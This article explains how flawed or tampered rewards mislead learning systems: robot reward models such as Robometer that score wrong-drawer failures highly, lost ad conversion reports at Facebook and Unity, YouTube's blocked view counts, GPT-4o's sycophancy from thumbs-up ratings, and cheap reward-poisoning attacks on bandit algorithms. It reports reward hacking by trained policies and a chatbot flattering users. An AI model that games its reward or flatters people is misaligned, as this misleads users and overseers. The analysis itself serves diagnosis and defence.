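Training can teach a robot to exploit a blocked camera view. In the best-known case, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on the judgments of people who watched short video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could judge depth.

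A miscalibrated sensor gives wrong readings whatever the robot does. Suppose a drawer sensor reads 10 percent too high and the robot earns its reward at a reading of 54 millimetres. The robot then only has to open the drawer about 49 millimetres. If pulling further takes time or effort, it will learn to stop there, and its records will show every attempt as a success.

Drift is an error that changes over time. If the same sensor's reading rises by 1 millimetre a week, after ten weeks an opening of 44 millimetres will earn the reward. Robots often learn from stored attempts, and the same motion would have different rewards in attempts from the first week and the tenth. If the reading falls instead, a policy that worked stops earning rewards, and further training may replace it with a worse one.

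A robot can learn the wrong target position if the camera used to score it moves. If a camera looks straight down from a height of one metre and a knock tilts it by one degree, the scene shifts by about 17 millimetres. Software that checks whether a part is within 10 millimetres of a fixed point in the image will then reject correct placements and accept ones that are about 17 millimetres off. Because the error is the same on every attempt, the robot can learn the wrong position as reliably as the correct one. The effect on a trained classifier is harder to predict, because the new images no longer resemble its training images.

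A second sensor may reveal that an instrument has shifted, and recalibration corrects the shift. Neither helps when the instruments work perfectly but the reward model scores their readings incorrectly.

### Full marks for the wrong object

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) compares RoboReward, a model that scores a robot's attempts at a task, with the paper's own model, also called Robometer. A robot arm had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table, which its initial policy managed 20 percent of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate was 55 percent with RoboReward's scores and 85 percent with Robometer's. RoboReward often gave its top score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. In this set-up a top score also ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the mistake and could not correct it.

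On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, RoboReward left the success rate at 20 percent and Robometer raised it to 70 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The bowl result, 11 successes against 17, could be partly luck, but the pot result, 4 against 14, is harder to explain that way.

Robometer learned from more than a million videos of robots and people, including many failed attempts. Besides estimating progress and success, it learned to pick which of two videos better fits an instruction. Some pairs showed a success and a failure, some showed two different tasks, and some combined a normal video with one in which part of the action ran backwards. On new pairs of different tasks, Robometer picked the right video 97.6 percent of the time.

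### The wrong drawer

Seven months later, *CriticHack* showed that Robometer makes a similar mistake. In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task but pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure.

The arm's initial policy came from human-style demonstrations, without any learned reward. The researchers then fine-tuned this policy for 5,040 attempts per run. After each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame became the reward. Control runs differed only in using the simulator's completion signal as the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had moved as a share of 54 millimetres.

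Robometer's rewards raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Both rose in all five runs. The completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward did no better than Robometer, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points.

The researchers also ran the policies on a real Franka arm in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

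| Reward used in fine-tuning | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, Franka arm | Wrong drawer, Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 points between the two rewards, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. All the fine-tuning was done in simulation, so this result shows that the habit carries over to hardware. It doesn't show that training on real video would create the habit, although Robometer's scores on the real videos suggest that it would. The initial policy's wrong-drawer failures received an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its trials.

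The Robometer policy did the job more often than before, but its remaining failures were of a different kind. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed that change.

### Why a rewarded failure spreads

Fine-tuning usually limits how far a policy can move from where it started. In KL-regularised training, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β keeps the policy close to the original. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Each possible attempt keeps its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward *r*:

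new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β).

The sign ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Attempts at the drawer task end in success, a wrong-drawer failure, or some other failure, in which the arm mostly achieves little. For the initial policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. The table uses the average score for each outcome in place of individual scores, and sets β to 0.5 for illustration.

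| Outcome | Share before | Average score | e^(*r*/β) | Share × multiplier | Predicted share | Share after real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% | 48% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.08, gives the predicted shares. Successes score higher than wrong-drawer failures, but this does little to limit the failures, because both score far above the feeble attempts that make up most of the initial behaviour. Both therefore become more common, and the feeble attempts become rarer. With weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average score of the other outcomes.

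The match in the table is close partly because β could be chosen freely. *CriticHack* used a stricter version, which reweighted the initial policy's 512 attempts one by one and set β from the reward gain that training actually achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-drawer failures was too low, possibly because the formula can only reweight behaviour that the policy already shows, while training can also produce new behaviour.

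Under stronger optimisation, the very highest scores start to dominate. In one large collection of drawer attempts, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. In a separate set of experiments, training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that shape the arm's motion, and the policy could concentrate on the patterns that scored highest. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the decline in true reward that the first section described. The earlier drawer result, in which success and failure rose together, is a milder stage of the same process.

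A stacking task gave the rule a harder test, because the researchers fixed their predictions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose mostly by position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. Robometer happened to give higher scores when the arm took a cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there.

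With a near-red decoy in the favoured position, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The rule predicted that training would go wrong, and training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the researchers swapped the two cubes and kept the same reward model, training eliminated wrong stacks. It also eliminated them when the researchers returned the decoy to the favoured position but mixed in attempts with a blue decoy, which Robometer scored low.

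### An average that hid the problem

Engineers usually test a reward model by checking whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's drawer attempts, which looks respectable.

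That figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, and Robometer told these from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The remaining 72 were wrong-drawer failures, for which the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850.

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. Researchers in medical imaging use the term "hidden stratification" for this problem, in which a good average conceals poor performance on an important subgroup. Here the problem gets worse with training because the subgroup the model misjudges grows.

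The low subgroup AUROC of 0.539 is a warning, but it compares wrong-drawer failures only with successes. On this task, the more relevant comparison is between the wrong-drawer score and the average score across everything the policy does. Across five runs of the noise-pattern experiment, the gap between those two scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the growth in wrong-drawer failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.10. Five runs is a small sample, but the difference is what the exponential formula predicts.

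Lee and colleagues reported that, on three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that such tests are a good guide to training. This is compatible with the finding above, because they measured performance by success rate, which also rose in the drawer experiment.

Robometer had trouble connecting the instruction to the right object. When the researchers rescored the drawer videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell to nearly zero, so the model does respond to the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than videos of the top drawer opening, 0.75 against 0.60. A stricter threshold does not fix this kind of error. In the noise-pattern experiment, a threshold of 0.6 passed 89 percent of wrong-drawer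 failures and 73 percent of successes, and failures also passed more often than successes at 0.5 and 0.7.

### A check before training and a repair

Since the rule depends only on the initial policy's behaviour, engineers can apply it before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make wrong-object failures more common. *CriticHack* applied this check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and its predictions were correct in all nine. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

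The check works only if someone has already defined the failure and knows which behaviour it competes with. That was the whole pool of attempts for the drawer and only correct stacks for the cubes. If the initial policy never produces a failure, there is no score to compare. The nine studies cover only two simulated tasks.

When the check flags a problem, the reward has to change, because training more cautiously does not solve the problem. Wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point, so a shorter run would only have made them less frequent.

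The repair removes the visual evidence that led to the undeserved score. After each attempt, the software copies the simulator's state, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the video frames again and scores them with the same Robometer. In the new frames of a wrong-drawer failure, the arm appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for such failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successful attempts kept almost all of their score.

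Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, nearly the same as training on the simulator's completion signal. On the Franka arm, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8 percent. In the bad stacking arrangement, wrong stacks no longer occurred and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

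A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre, failed badly on the drawers. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts but nudged another drawer in 85 of those successes. Training on this rule cut successes to 25 of 512.

Re-rendering works only where a simulator can put objects back, so it cannot correct a reward during training on a physical robot. It also hides side effects by design. If an arm opened the middle drawer and also wrenched out the upper one, the new frames would not show what happened to the upper drawer. A robot that has to keep its surroundings intact needs a separate measurement for that.

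### Near misses as training data

A reward model can also learn to reject failures that look very much like success if its training data contain enough of them. Engineers call these examples hard negatives. To reduce false positives, Johannsmeier and Narang recorded half-inserted parts, crooked parts and memory modules touching the wrong slot.

Hard negatives are scarcer for general models, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues made them from videos of successes. They either replaced the instruction with one the robot had not carried out, sometimes only slightly different, or cut the video off before the task was finished. Liang and colleagues also used mismatched pairs of videos and instructions. Without these pairs, the agreement between Robometer's ranking of attempts and the true ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement.

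Robometer and RoboReward both failed to distinguish between two drawers in the same cabinet. Pairs drawn from different tasks are probably too easy, since a model can tell a drawer from a cup without learning which drawer the instruction means. That would explain how Robometer could score 97.6 percent on such pairs and still confuse the drawers. RoboReward was trained on near-miss instructions and did no better. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle one and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top one. *CriticHack* recommends using videos of the same action performed on a different object in the same scene.

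A much smaller model, a simple success classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts at this one task, solved the drawer problem. Used as the reward, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Robometer, starting from the same policy, raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two models' scores worked no better than using the classifier alone. Three quarters of the labelled attempts came from policies in earlier development experiments, including some policies trained against a learned reward, so the classifier had probably seen the kinds of failure that such training encourages.

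## Recommendation and advertising systems that learn from incomplete data

An advertising system usually gets a report only when somebody buys something, whereas a robot's camera produces a reading after every attempt, even if the reading is wrong. The advertising system counts every ad without a report as a failure, so it cannot distinguish a purchase whose report was lost from no purchase. Recommendation systems, which choose videos, films or products for each user, depend on reports of views and likes in much the same way.

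### From a tap to a training example

Suppose someone taps an ad for a jacket in the Facebook app on an iPhone and buys the jacket on the shop's website. The app records the tap and opens the shop's page in a browser. The page contains a short program from Facebook, called a pixel, that sends Facebook a message when the person pays. Facebook matches the purchase to the tap and adds the result to the data its ad system learns from.

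Several outside parties can change this count. Apple, which makes the operating system, decides whether the Facebook app may track the person across other companies' apps and websites. The browser can delete the cookie that connects the purchase to the tap. An ad blocker can stop the pixel's message from leaving the computer. The advertiser chooses where to put the pixel and which events it reports, and may install it wrongly. Many advertisers pay an analytics supplier to work out which ad network deserves credit for a sale, and the supplier's rules also affect the count.

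*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising firm Criteo, describes a common way that such companies use these records. One model estimates the chance that a person will click on an ad, and another estimates the chance that a click will lead to a sale. The system multiplies the two and shows the ad with the highest result. A lost purchase report lowers only the second estimate, so the person appears in the records as someone who clicks readily and never buys.

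### How missing reports change a ranking

Let *v* be the average true value of showing an ad to someone in a particular group, and let *p* be the probability that a purchase by that group reaches the system. If large and small purchases are equally likely to go missing, then

observed value = *p* × *v*.

For example, if 1,000 ads lead to 20 purchases worth $10 each to the advertiser, each ad is worth an average of 20 cents. If a quarter of the purchase reports go missing, the system records 15 purchases and values each ad at 15 cents.

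When *p* is the same for every group, all the values shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same, but a system that bids what an ad seems to be worth will bid too little everywhere and lose auctions it should have won. Its estimates also become noisier, because a count of 100 purchases typically varies by about 10 percent by chance, and a count of 25 by about 20 percent.

When *p* differs between groups, the system can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose group A is worth 20 percent more than group B, but only 75 percent of A's purchases reach the system, while all of B's do. The system then estimates A's value at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times B's and ranks A below B.

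In the extreme case, the system receives no purchase data from one group. Suppose the owners of two phone models are equally good customers, so that 1,000 ads on either model are worth $10 and cost $6. The system records every purchase on phone B but none on phone A. If it can tell the phones apart, it values ads on A at zero, stops advertising there and loses half its profit. If it cannot tell them apart and shows each phone the same number of ads, it observes an average value of $5 per 1,000, which is less than the price, so it stops advertising on both. If the price were $4, it would keep advertising on both and lose no profit. Hiding the phone model from the system may therefore reduce the damage or increase it.

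If engineers know *p* for each group, they can divide the recorded value by it and recover the true value on average. This does not work for phone A, where *p* is zero. It also fails if engineers know only the overall rate. Suppose two groups of equal size and value report 70 percent and 100 percent of their purchases. The recorded total is then 85 percent of the true total, and dividing every value by 0.85 corrects the total. But the adjusted values for the two groups are 0.82 and 1.18 times their true values, and the ranking is as wrong as before.

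Recommendation engineers face an easier version of this problem when their system shows some items more often than others, because it can log the probability of choosing each item. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) at Netflix use these probabilities to correct for unequal exposure. But nobody logs the probability that a purchase report will get lost, so engineers have to estimate it from another source.

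This kind of error can persist after its cause is fixed. Once a system has stopped advertising on phone A, repairing the reports helps it learn the phone's value only if it still shows some ads there. The example system in Merkov and colleagues' paper makes a fixed share of its choices at random. With ten options and a random share of 10 percent, even the lowest-ranked option gets 1 percent of the displays. With no random choices, that option might get none, and the system would never correct its error.

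Merkov and colleagues also show that a complete record of clicks can mislead a model that lacks some of the information behind earlier choices. In their simulation, the engineers removed a feature that the previous day's system had used to choose recommendations. The click rate dropped for a day and then recovered because the model trained only on the previous day's log. But in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, the models with and without the feature learned from a shared log, and the losses of the model without it lasted as long as the test.

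### Apple's permission rule

After Apple's consent rule took effect in April 2021, only about a quarter of iPhone users agreed to tracking, according to estimates cited by Digiday. Facebook planned to start using two replacement measurement systems on April 27, according to its *Preparing our partners for iOS 14* (2020). One was SKAdNetwork, an earlier Apple system for reporting app installs without identifying the user, and the other was Facebook's own Aggregated Event Measurement.

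Even with these replacements, Facebook was underreporting iOS web conversions by about 15 percent, according to a September estimate by Facebook vice president Graham Mudd, reported in MediaPost's *Facebook iOS Fallout*. These conversions are purchases and similar events on websites after an iPhone or iPad user responds to an ad. If the ad system learned from the same incomplete count, *p* was about 0.85. To rank equally with a user whose purchases were all reported, an iPhone user would then have had to be worth about 18 percent more.

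The 15 percent was an average, and NBC Bay Area reported that Facebook described a "broad range" among advertisers. An advertiser could not easily find out which customers' purchases were missing from its data. Supermetrics' *Facebook Ads and iOS 14* explains that from April 26 Facebook stopped breaking down many purchases on outside websites and apps by age, gender, country or type of device, and reports listed them all as "unknown". An advertiser could see that total sales looked low, but not whether the loss was equal across customer groups, which determines whether the ranking changes.

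In February 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, put the gap at about 8 percent. AdExchanger's *Meta Claims Underreporting For iOS Web Conversions Is Now Down* attributes the improvement partly to statistical estimates of missing purchases and partly to wider use of a tool that sends sales records directly from an advertiser's server to Meta. Sending records this way avoids the browser and its ad blocker, but it relies more on the advertiser's records, which can be wrong. The 8 percent is also Meta's own estimate of an average. As the example with two groups showed, a total can be nearly right while the system still undervalues one group.

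Meta expected Apple's changes to reduce its 2022 revenue by $10 billion. That figure is a poor measure of the revenue lost to missing reports, because the changes also made it harder to choose whom to show an ad.

### Seven months without reports from one phone

A separate fault at Facebook closely resembled the example of the two phones. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Undercounted SKAdNetwork Conversions For iPhone 12 Users Since February*, from February to August 2021 Facebook received no SKAdNetwork reports from people using its app on an iPhone 12. Instagram users were unaffected. The missing reports amounted to about 10 percent of all SKAdNetwork conversions. By April, Apple had sold more than 100 million of these phones, and the analyst John Koetsier described their owners as the most valuable customers on the most profitable mobile platform.

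The fault affected campaigns in which Facebook's system looked for people likely to spend money or take some other action, so it could distort the system's choices as well as the advertisers' reports. However, SKAdNetwork gives advertisers no data about individual devices, so the fault was more likely to make whole campaigns look bad than to make iPhone 12 owners look like poor customers. If two campaigns were equally good, but iPhone 12 owners made 40 percent of the purchases in one and 10 percent in the other, Facebook would have recorded 60 percent of the first campaign's purchases and 90 percent of the second's. The first would have looked a third worse. Koetsier said the fault "certainly had an impact" on where advertisers spent their money, which is plausible, but he gave no figures.

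No outsider could have caught the fault at the time. Facebook did not share the reports with advertisers or their analytics suppliers, so they had nothing to check its totals against.

In a later case, the analytics supplier Singular did catch a fault, this time in Apple's SKAdNetwork. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Is Reverting To SKAdNetwork 3 Due To A Bug*, Singular found that reports from version 4 were arriving with their conversion values set to zero, and Meta went back to version 3. A false zero can be harder to notice than a missing report, because the number of reports looks normal.

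Engineers can avoid part of this problem by recording "unknown" separately from "none". For example, PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed* (2026) describes an interview in which YouTube's Todd Beaupré said his team took care not to treat a disabled comment section as a sign that nobody was engaging with a video. This is easy with comments because YouTube knows when a creator has switched them off, but an ad network does not know when a purchase report has failed to arrive.

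### Unity's $110 million

Unity makes software for building video games and runs an advertising network inside mobile games. Its tool Audience Pinpointer used machine learning to decide how much to bid to show an ad to a particular player. Early in 2022 the tool's performance dropped, and in May Unity estimated that the problem would cost it about $110 million in revenue that year.

People often retell this as a story about one customer's bad data, but the company described two faults. The chief executive, John Riccitiello, whose remarks appear in the transcript Statementdog's *Unity Software Inc (U) 2022 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2022), first named a fault in Unity's own platform that made Audience Pinpointer less accurate. He then said that Unity had lost the value of some of its training data, "due in part" to taking in bad data from a large customer. He did not say what was wrong with the data or how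 much of the $110 million each fault had caused. So the figure is not the price of one bad data supplier, and even the loss of training data had other causes. (What such a supplier might owe is a legal question for a later section.)

The figure also includes more than the effect of bad predictions, because Unity delayed several new products when it moved engineers to the repair. A model trained on bad data keeps making poor choices even after the data is discarded, so Unity had to rebuild the data, then retrain the model, then wait for customers to increase their spending again. It expected about $66 million of the loss in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth.

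### YouTube's missing desktop views

In August 2025 many YouTube creators noticed that their view counts had dropped. 9to5Google's *YouTube addresses lower view counts* reports that views on computers fell by around 50 percent while views on televisions, phones and tablets held steady. YouTube said it had found no systemic issue and suggested possible causes, including the end of the summer holidays and ad blockers.

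When someone plays a YouTube video, the player sends background messages that record what happened. On August 11, the volunteers who maintain EasyPrivacy, a list of tracking requests for ad blockers to stop, added one of these messages to the list. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube View Drops Likely Tied To Ad-Block List Change* explains that blocking it may have prevented YouTube from counting a view even though the video played normally. The volunteers disabled the rule on September 10, but according to TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop* (2025), another widely used list added a similar rule the same day and kept it until September 17.

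In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, the creator Geerling (2025) found that his monthly views had fallen by 40 to 50 percent while his likes, comments and advertising revenue stayed about the same. On September 19, two days after the second rule disappeared, his desktop views were back to roughly their old level.

Figures from another channel fit this account. *YouTube clarifies view drops amid algorithm concerns* (PPC Land, 2025) reports that computers supplied 56 percent of Bellular News's combined computer and phone views in July and 39.3 percent after August 13. If phone views stayed level, computer views must have fallen by about 49 percent. The channel's views per like also dropped, from 26.4 to 15.36. The article suggested that a change to YouTube's algorithm was responsible, but it appeared before the counts recovered and did not consider the filter lists. A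 seasonal decline or a new algorithm would not easily explain why computer views halved while likes held steady, or why those views returned so soon after the rule was removed. YouTube has never published its own breakdown, but the filter lists are very probably the main cause.

Much less is known about the effect on recommendations. Geerling worried that YouTube might recommend technical channels less because their audiences use more ad blockers, a clear case of unequal loss if it happened. YouTube tells creators that its recommendations depend on whether viewers click, watch and respond positively, and Beaupré said that no single measure decides the ranking. The public view count may therefore have little effect on recommendations. If YouTube had recommended these channels much less, their likes and advertising revenue should have fallen too, but Geerling's did not. This evidence is indirect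 and comes from a few channels over about five weeks.

One reason for caution is that YouTube's homepage relies mainly on a person's watch history, and blocking a message can interfere with that history. A participant in *(EasyPrivacy) Filter question*, an old thread on an ad-blocking forum, explained that the EasyPrivacy list exempted a different YouTube message because the history feature had stopped working. It is unclear whether the message blocked in 2025 had any role in watch history.

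### Ratings as rewards

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer can also be an incomplete measurement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several rewards, and a model update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a made-up example, the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, but users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, so the combined reward can favor the flattering answer.

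| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than a third of the total reward, even if the main reward is unchanged and every rating is sincere.

Such ratings record how people feel just after reading an answer. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it a month later is unlikely to go back and change the rating. In the formula, immediate pleasure therefore has a much higher chance of being recorded than later regret. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

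Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users, and both looked good. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so whatever the new reward had encouraged was likely to score well. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

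It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good separately may have caused the problem together. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings, which would have been the obvious way to measure their effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

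### What data checks can catch

Data validation means testing records before a model learns from them. Engineers check that each record has the right format and plausible values, and that each source sends about the expected number of records. Monitoring means watching the running system for changes that need an explanation. For each fault, the table gives one check that would probably have caught it and one that would probably have missed it.

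| Fault | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases lost after Apple's rule | Comparing reported sales with shops' own records | Checking the format of each report |
| No reports from the iPhone 12 | Making test installs on every phone model | Comparing this month with last month |
| Bad data from Unity's customer | Holding back unusual data until other sources agree | Checking total volume |
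| Fault in Unity's platform | Comparing predictions with later results | Checking customers' data on arrival |
| Blocked YouTube messages | Comparing views with likes, separately for each device | Looking only at total views |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testing for flattery without using user ratings | Checking that ratings are genuine |

The two Unity rows are the least certain, because the company never described either fault in detail.

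The sudden-change alarms in many monitoring systems would not have caught the iPhone 12 problem. Facebook's undercount began when it started running this type of campaign in February, so there was no accurate month to compare with. A test install can reveal such a problem without past data. An engineer taps an ad on each phone model, installs the app and waits for the report. If none arrives from one model, something is wrong.

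Comparing similar items can reveal a fault that affects only one of them. Guo and colleagues estimate how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a title and the recommender put its next choice in that place. When the estimate for one title suddenly dropped while those for similar titles stayed steady, engineers investigated and found that the system had misattributed the title's positive training labels. The method has some independent support from 11 experiments that actually removed rows of titles from the homepage, where estimates of this kind explained about 82 percent of the variation in the results. However, comparing titles would not have revealed a fault that affected all the similar ones equally.

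Unity's newer system, Vector, tries to stop bad data before the model learns from it. According to AdExchanger's *Unity's AI Ad Platform Is Out Of Beta After A Complete Rebuild*, Vector isolates an unusual surge in traffic and checks whether the pattern repeats or also appears elsewhere in the network. It discards the surge if neither happens and starts learning from it if it looks like a trend. This should work well against a brief burst of bad records from one customer, but less well against a persistent fault like the missing iPhone 12 reports, which repeated the same pattern every day for almost seven months.

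Sometimes a count changes because the platform redefines it. On August 24, 2026, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame of every video. Previously, a long video had to play for an unpublished length of time. As PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) points out, public counts will rise without any increase in viewing, and YouTube has not mentioned adjusting older figures to match. An outside company training a model on public view counts would have to record the date of the change itself, or its model may learn that newer videos are more popular.

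## How outsiders can steer a learning agent through its rewards

Someone who can choose which rewards to change needs far fewer changes to do serious damage than when nobody chooses, as with the purchase reports that went missing from Facebook's records. The effect is easiest to calculate for bandit algorithms, a simple kind of learning agent that companies use to recommend articles, place ads and rank search results.

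### Learning which option pays best

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A news site faces this problem when it picks one article for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicks on that article.

A bandit algorithm has to spend some rounds on options that look poor, in case the early results were misleading. The ε-greedy algorithm usually picks the option with the highest average so far, but picks at random in a share of rounds that shrinks over time. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, picks the option with the highest score, where

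score = average observed reward + 3σ√(log *t* / N).

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, *t* is the current round number, log is the natural logarithm, and N is the number of times the algorithm has picked that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks whenever the algorithm picks the option and grows very slowly while the algorithm picks other options. The algorithm therefore keeps retrying an option that looks poor, but less and less often.

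### Why the attack is cheap

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can change rewards before a learning algorithm receives them. In each round, the attacker sees which option the algorithm picked and the true reward, then decides whether to change that reward. The attacker wants the algorithm to pick a target option almost every time, even though another option is better. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the total size of the changes.

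Raising the target's rewards would work, but the attacker would have to make many changes. Once the algorithm learns to pick the target, it does so in nearly every round, and the attacker has to raise the reward each time.

An attacker needs to change rewards far less if it leaves the target option alone and lowers the rewards of the others. When the algorithm tries a better option, the attacker reports a low reward, which pulls that option's average below the target's. The algorithm then turns to the target, whose rewards need no changes. It still tries the better option occasionally, and the attacker lowers those rewards too, but this happens less often over time. The attacker does not need to know the true averages in advance, because it can estimate them well enough from the rewards it intercepts.

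Jun and colleagues proved that, over T rounds, this attack makes ε-greedy or UCB pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while changing the rewards by a total amount roughly proportional to log T.

### A million rounds

Suppose a site uses UCB to choose between articles A and B. A's average reward is 0.6, B's is 0.5, and σ is 0.1. The attacker wants the site to show B, so it keeps A's reported average at least 0.1 below B's.

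The site will then show A only if A's bonus is large enough to close the gap. At round one million, log *t* is about 13.8, so A's bonus after N showings is 0.3 × √(13.8/N). By the 125th showing, the bonus is below 0.1, which is too small to close the gap. Under Jun and colleagues' theorem, which allows a little extra for the opening rounds, there is a 95 percent probability that the site shows A at most 126 times and B in the other rounds, at least 999,874 of them.

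Lowering 126 rewards from about 0.6 to about 0.4 reduces their total by about 25. The attacker also needs a safety margin because the estimates of the averages are uncertain, and this adds at most another 24 to the reduction. The table compares this attack with two alternatives.

| Method | Rewards changed | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower A, keeping it 0.1 below B | At most 126 | At most 50 |
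| Lower A further, keeping it 0.37 below B | At most 11 | About 11 at most |
| Raise B above A | Nearly 1,000,000 | More than 100,000 |

The second method suits an attacker who knows how many rounds there will be. In all three cases the site loses about 100,000 in true reward, because it shows an article worth 0.5 instead of one worth 0.6. With the first method, the site loses about 2,000 units of true reward for each unit of change. If the site ran for ten million rounds, it would show A at most 21 more times.

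These limits are conservative. In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB picked the target 156 times without Jun and colleagues' attack and in all but two rounds with it. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the attack raised the number of times ε-greedy picked the target from 6 to 9,994.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in this model can see every choice and every true reward, and can overwrite a reward before the algorithm learns from it. Jun and colleagues point out that large companies collect rewards and update their algorithms in separate systems, so an attacker could intervene where the data passes between them. That would take an intruder or a dishonest employee, not an ordinary customer.

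The result also assumes that a reward can be any number. In the example, the attacker would typically have to lower the first reward it changes to about −1.05 to bring A's average over two showings down far enough, but click counts and star ratings cannot be negative.

Another assumption is that the algorithm explores less and less. If the site instead made 1 percent of its choices at random forever, a million rounds would include about 10,000 random choices, and about 5,000 of them would be A. The attacker would have to change thousands of rewards, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The random choices that help a system recover from lost data, as in the previous section, therefore also increase the number of rewards the attacker must change.

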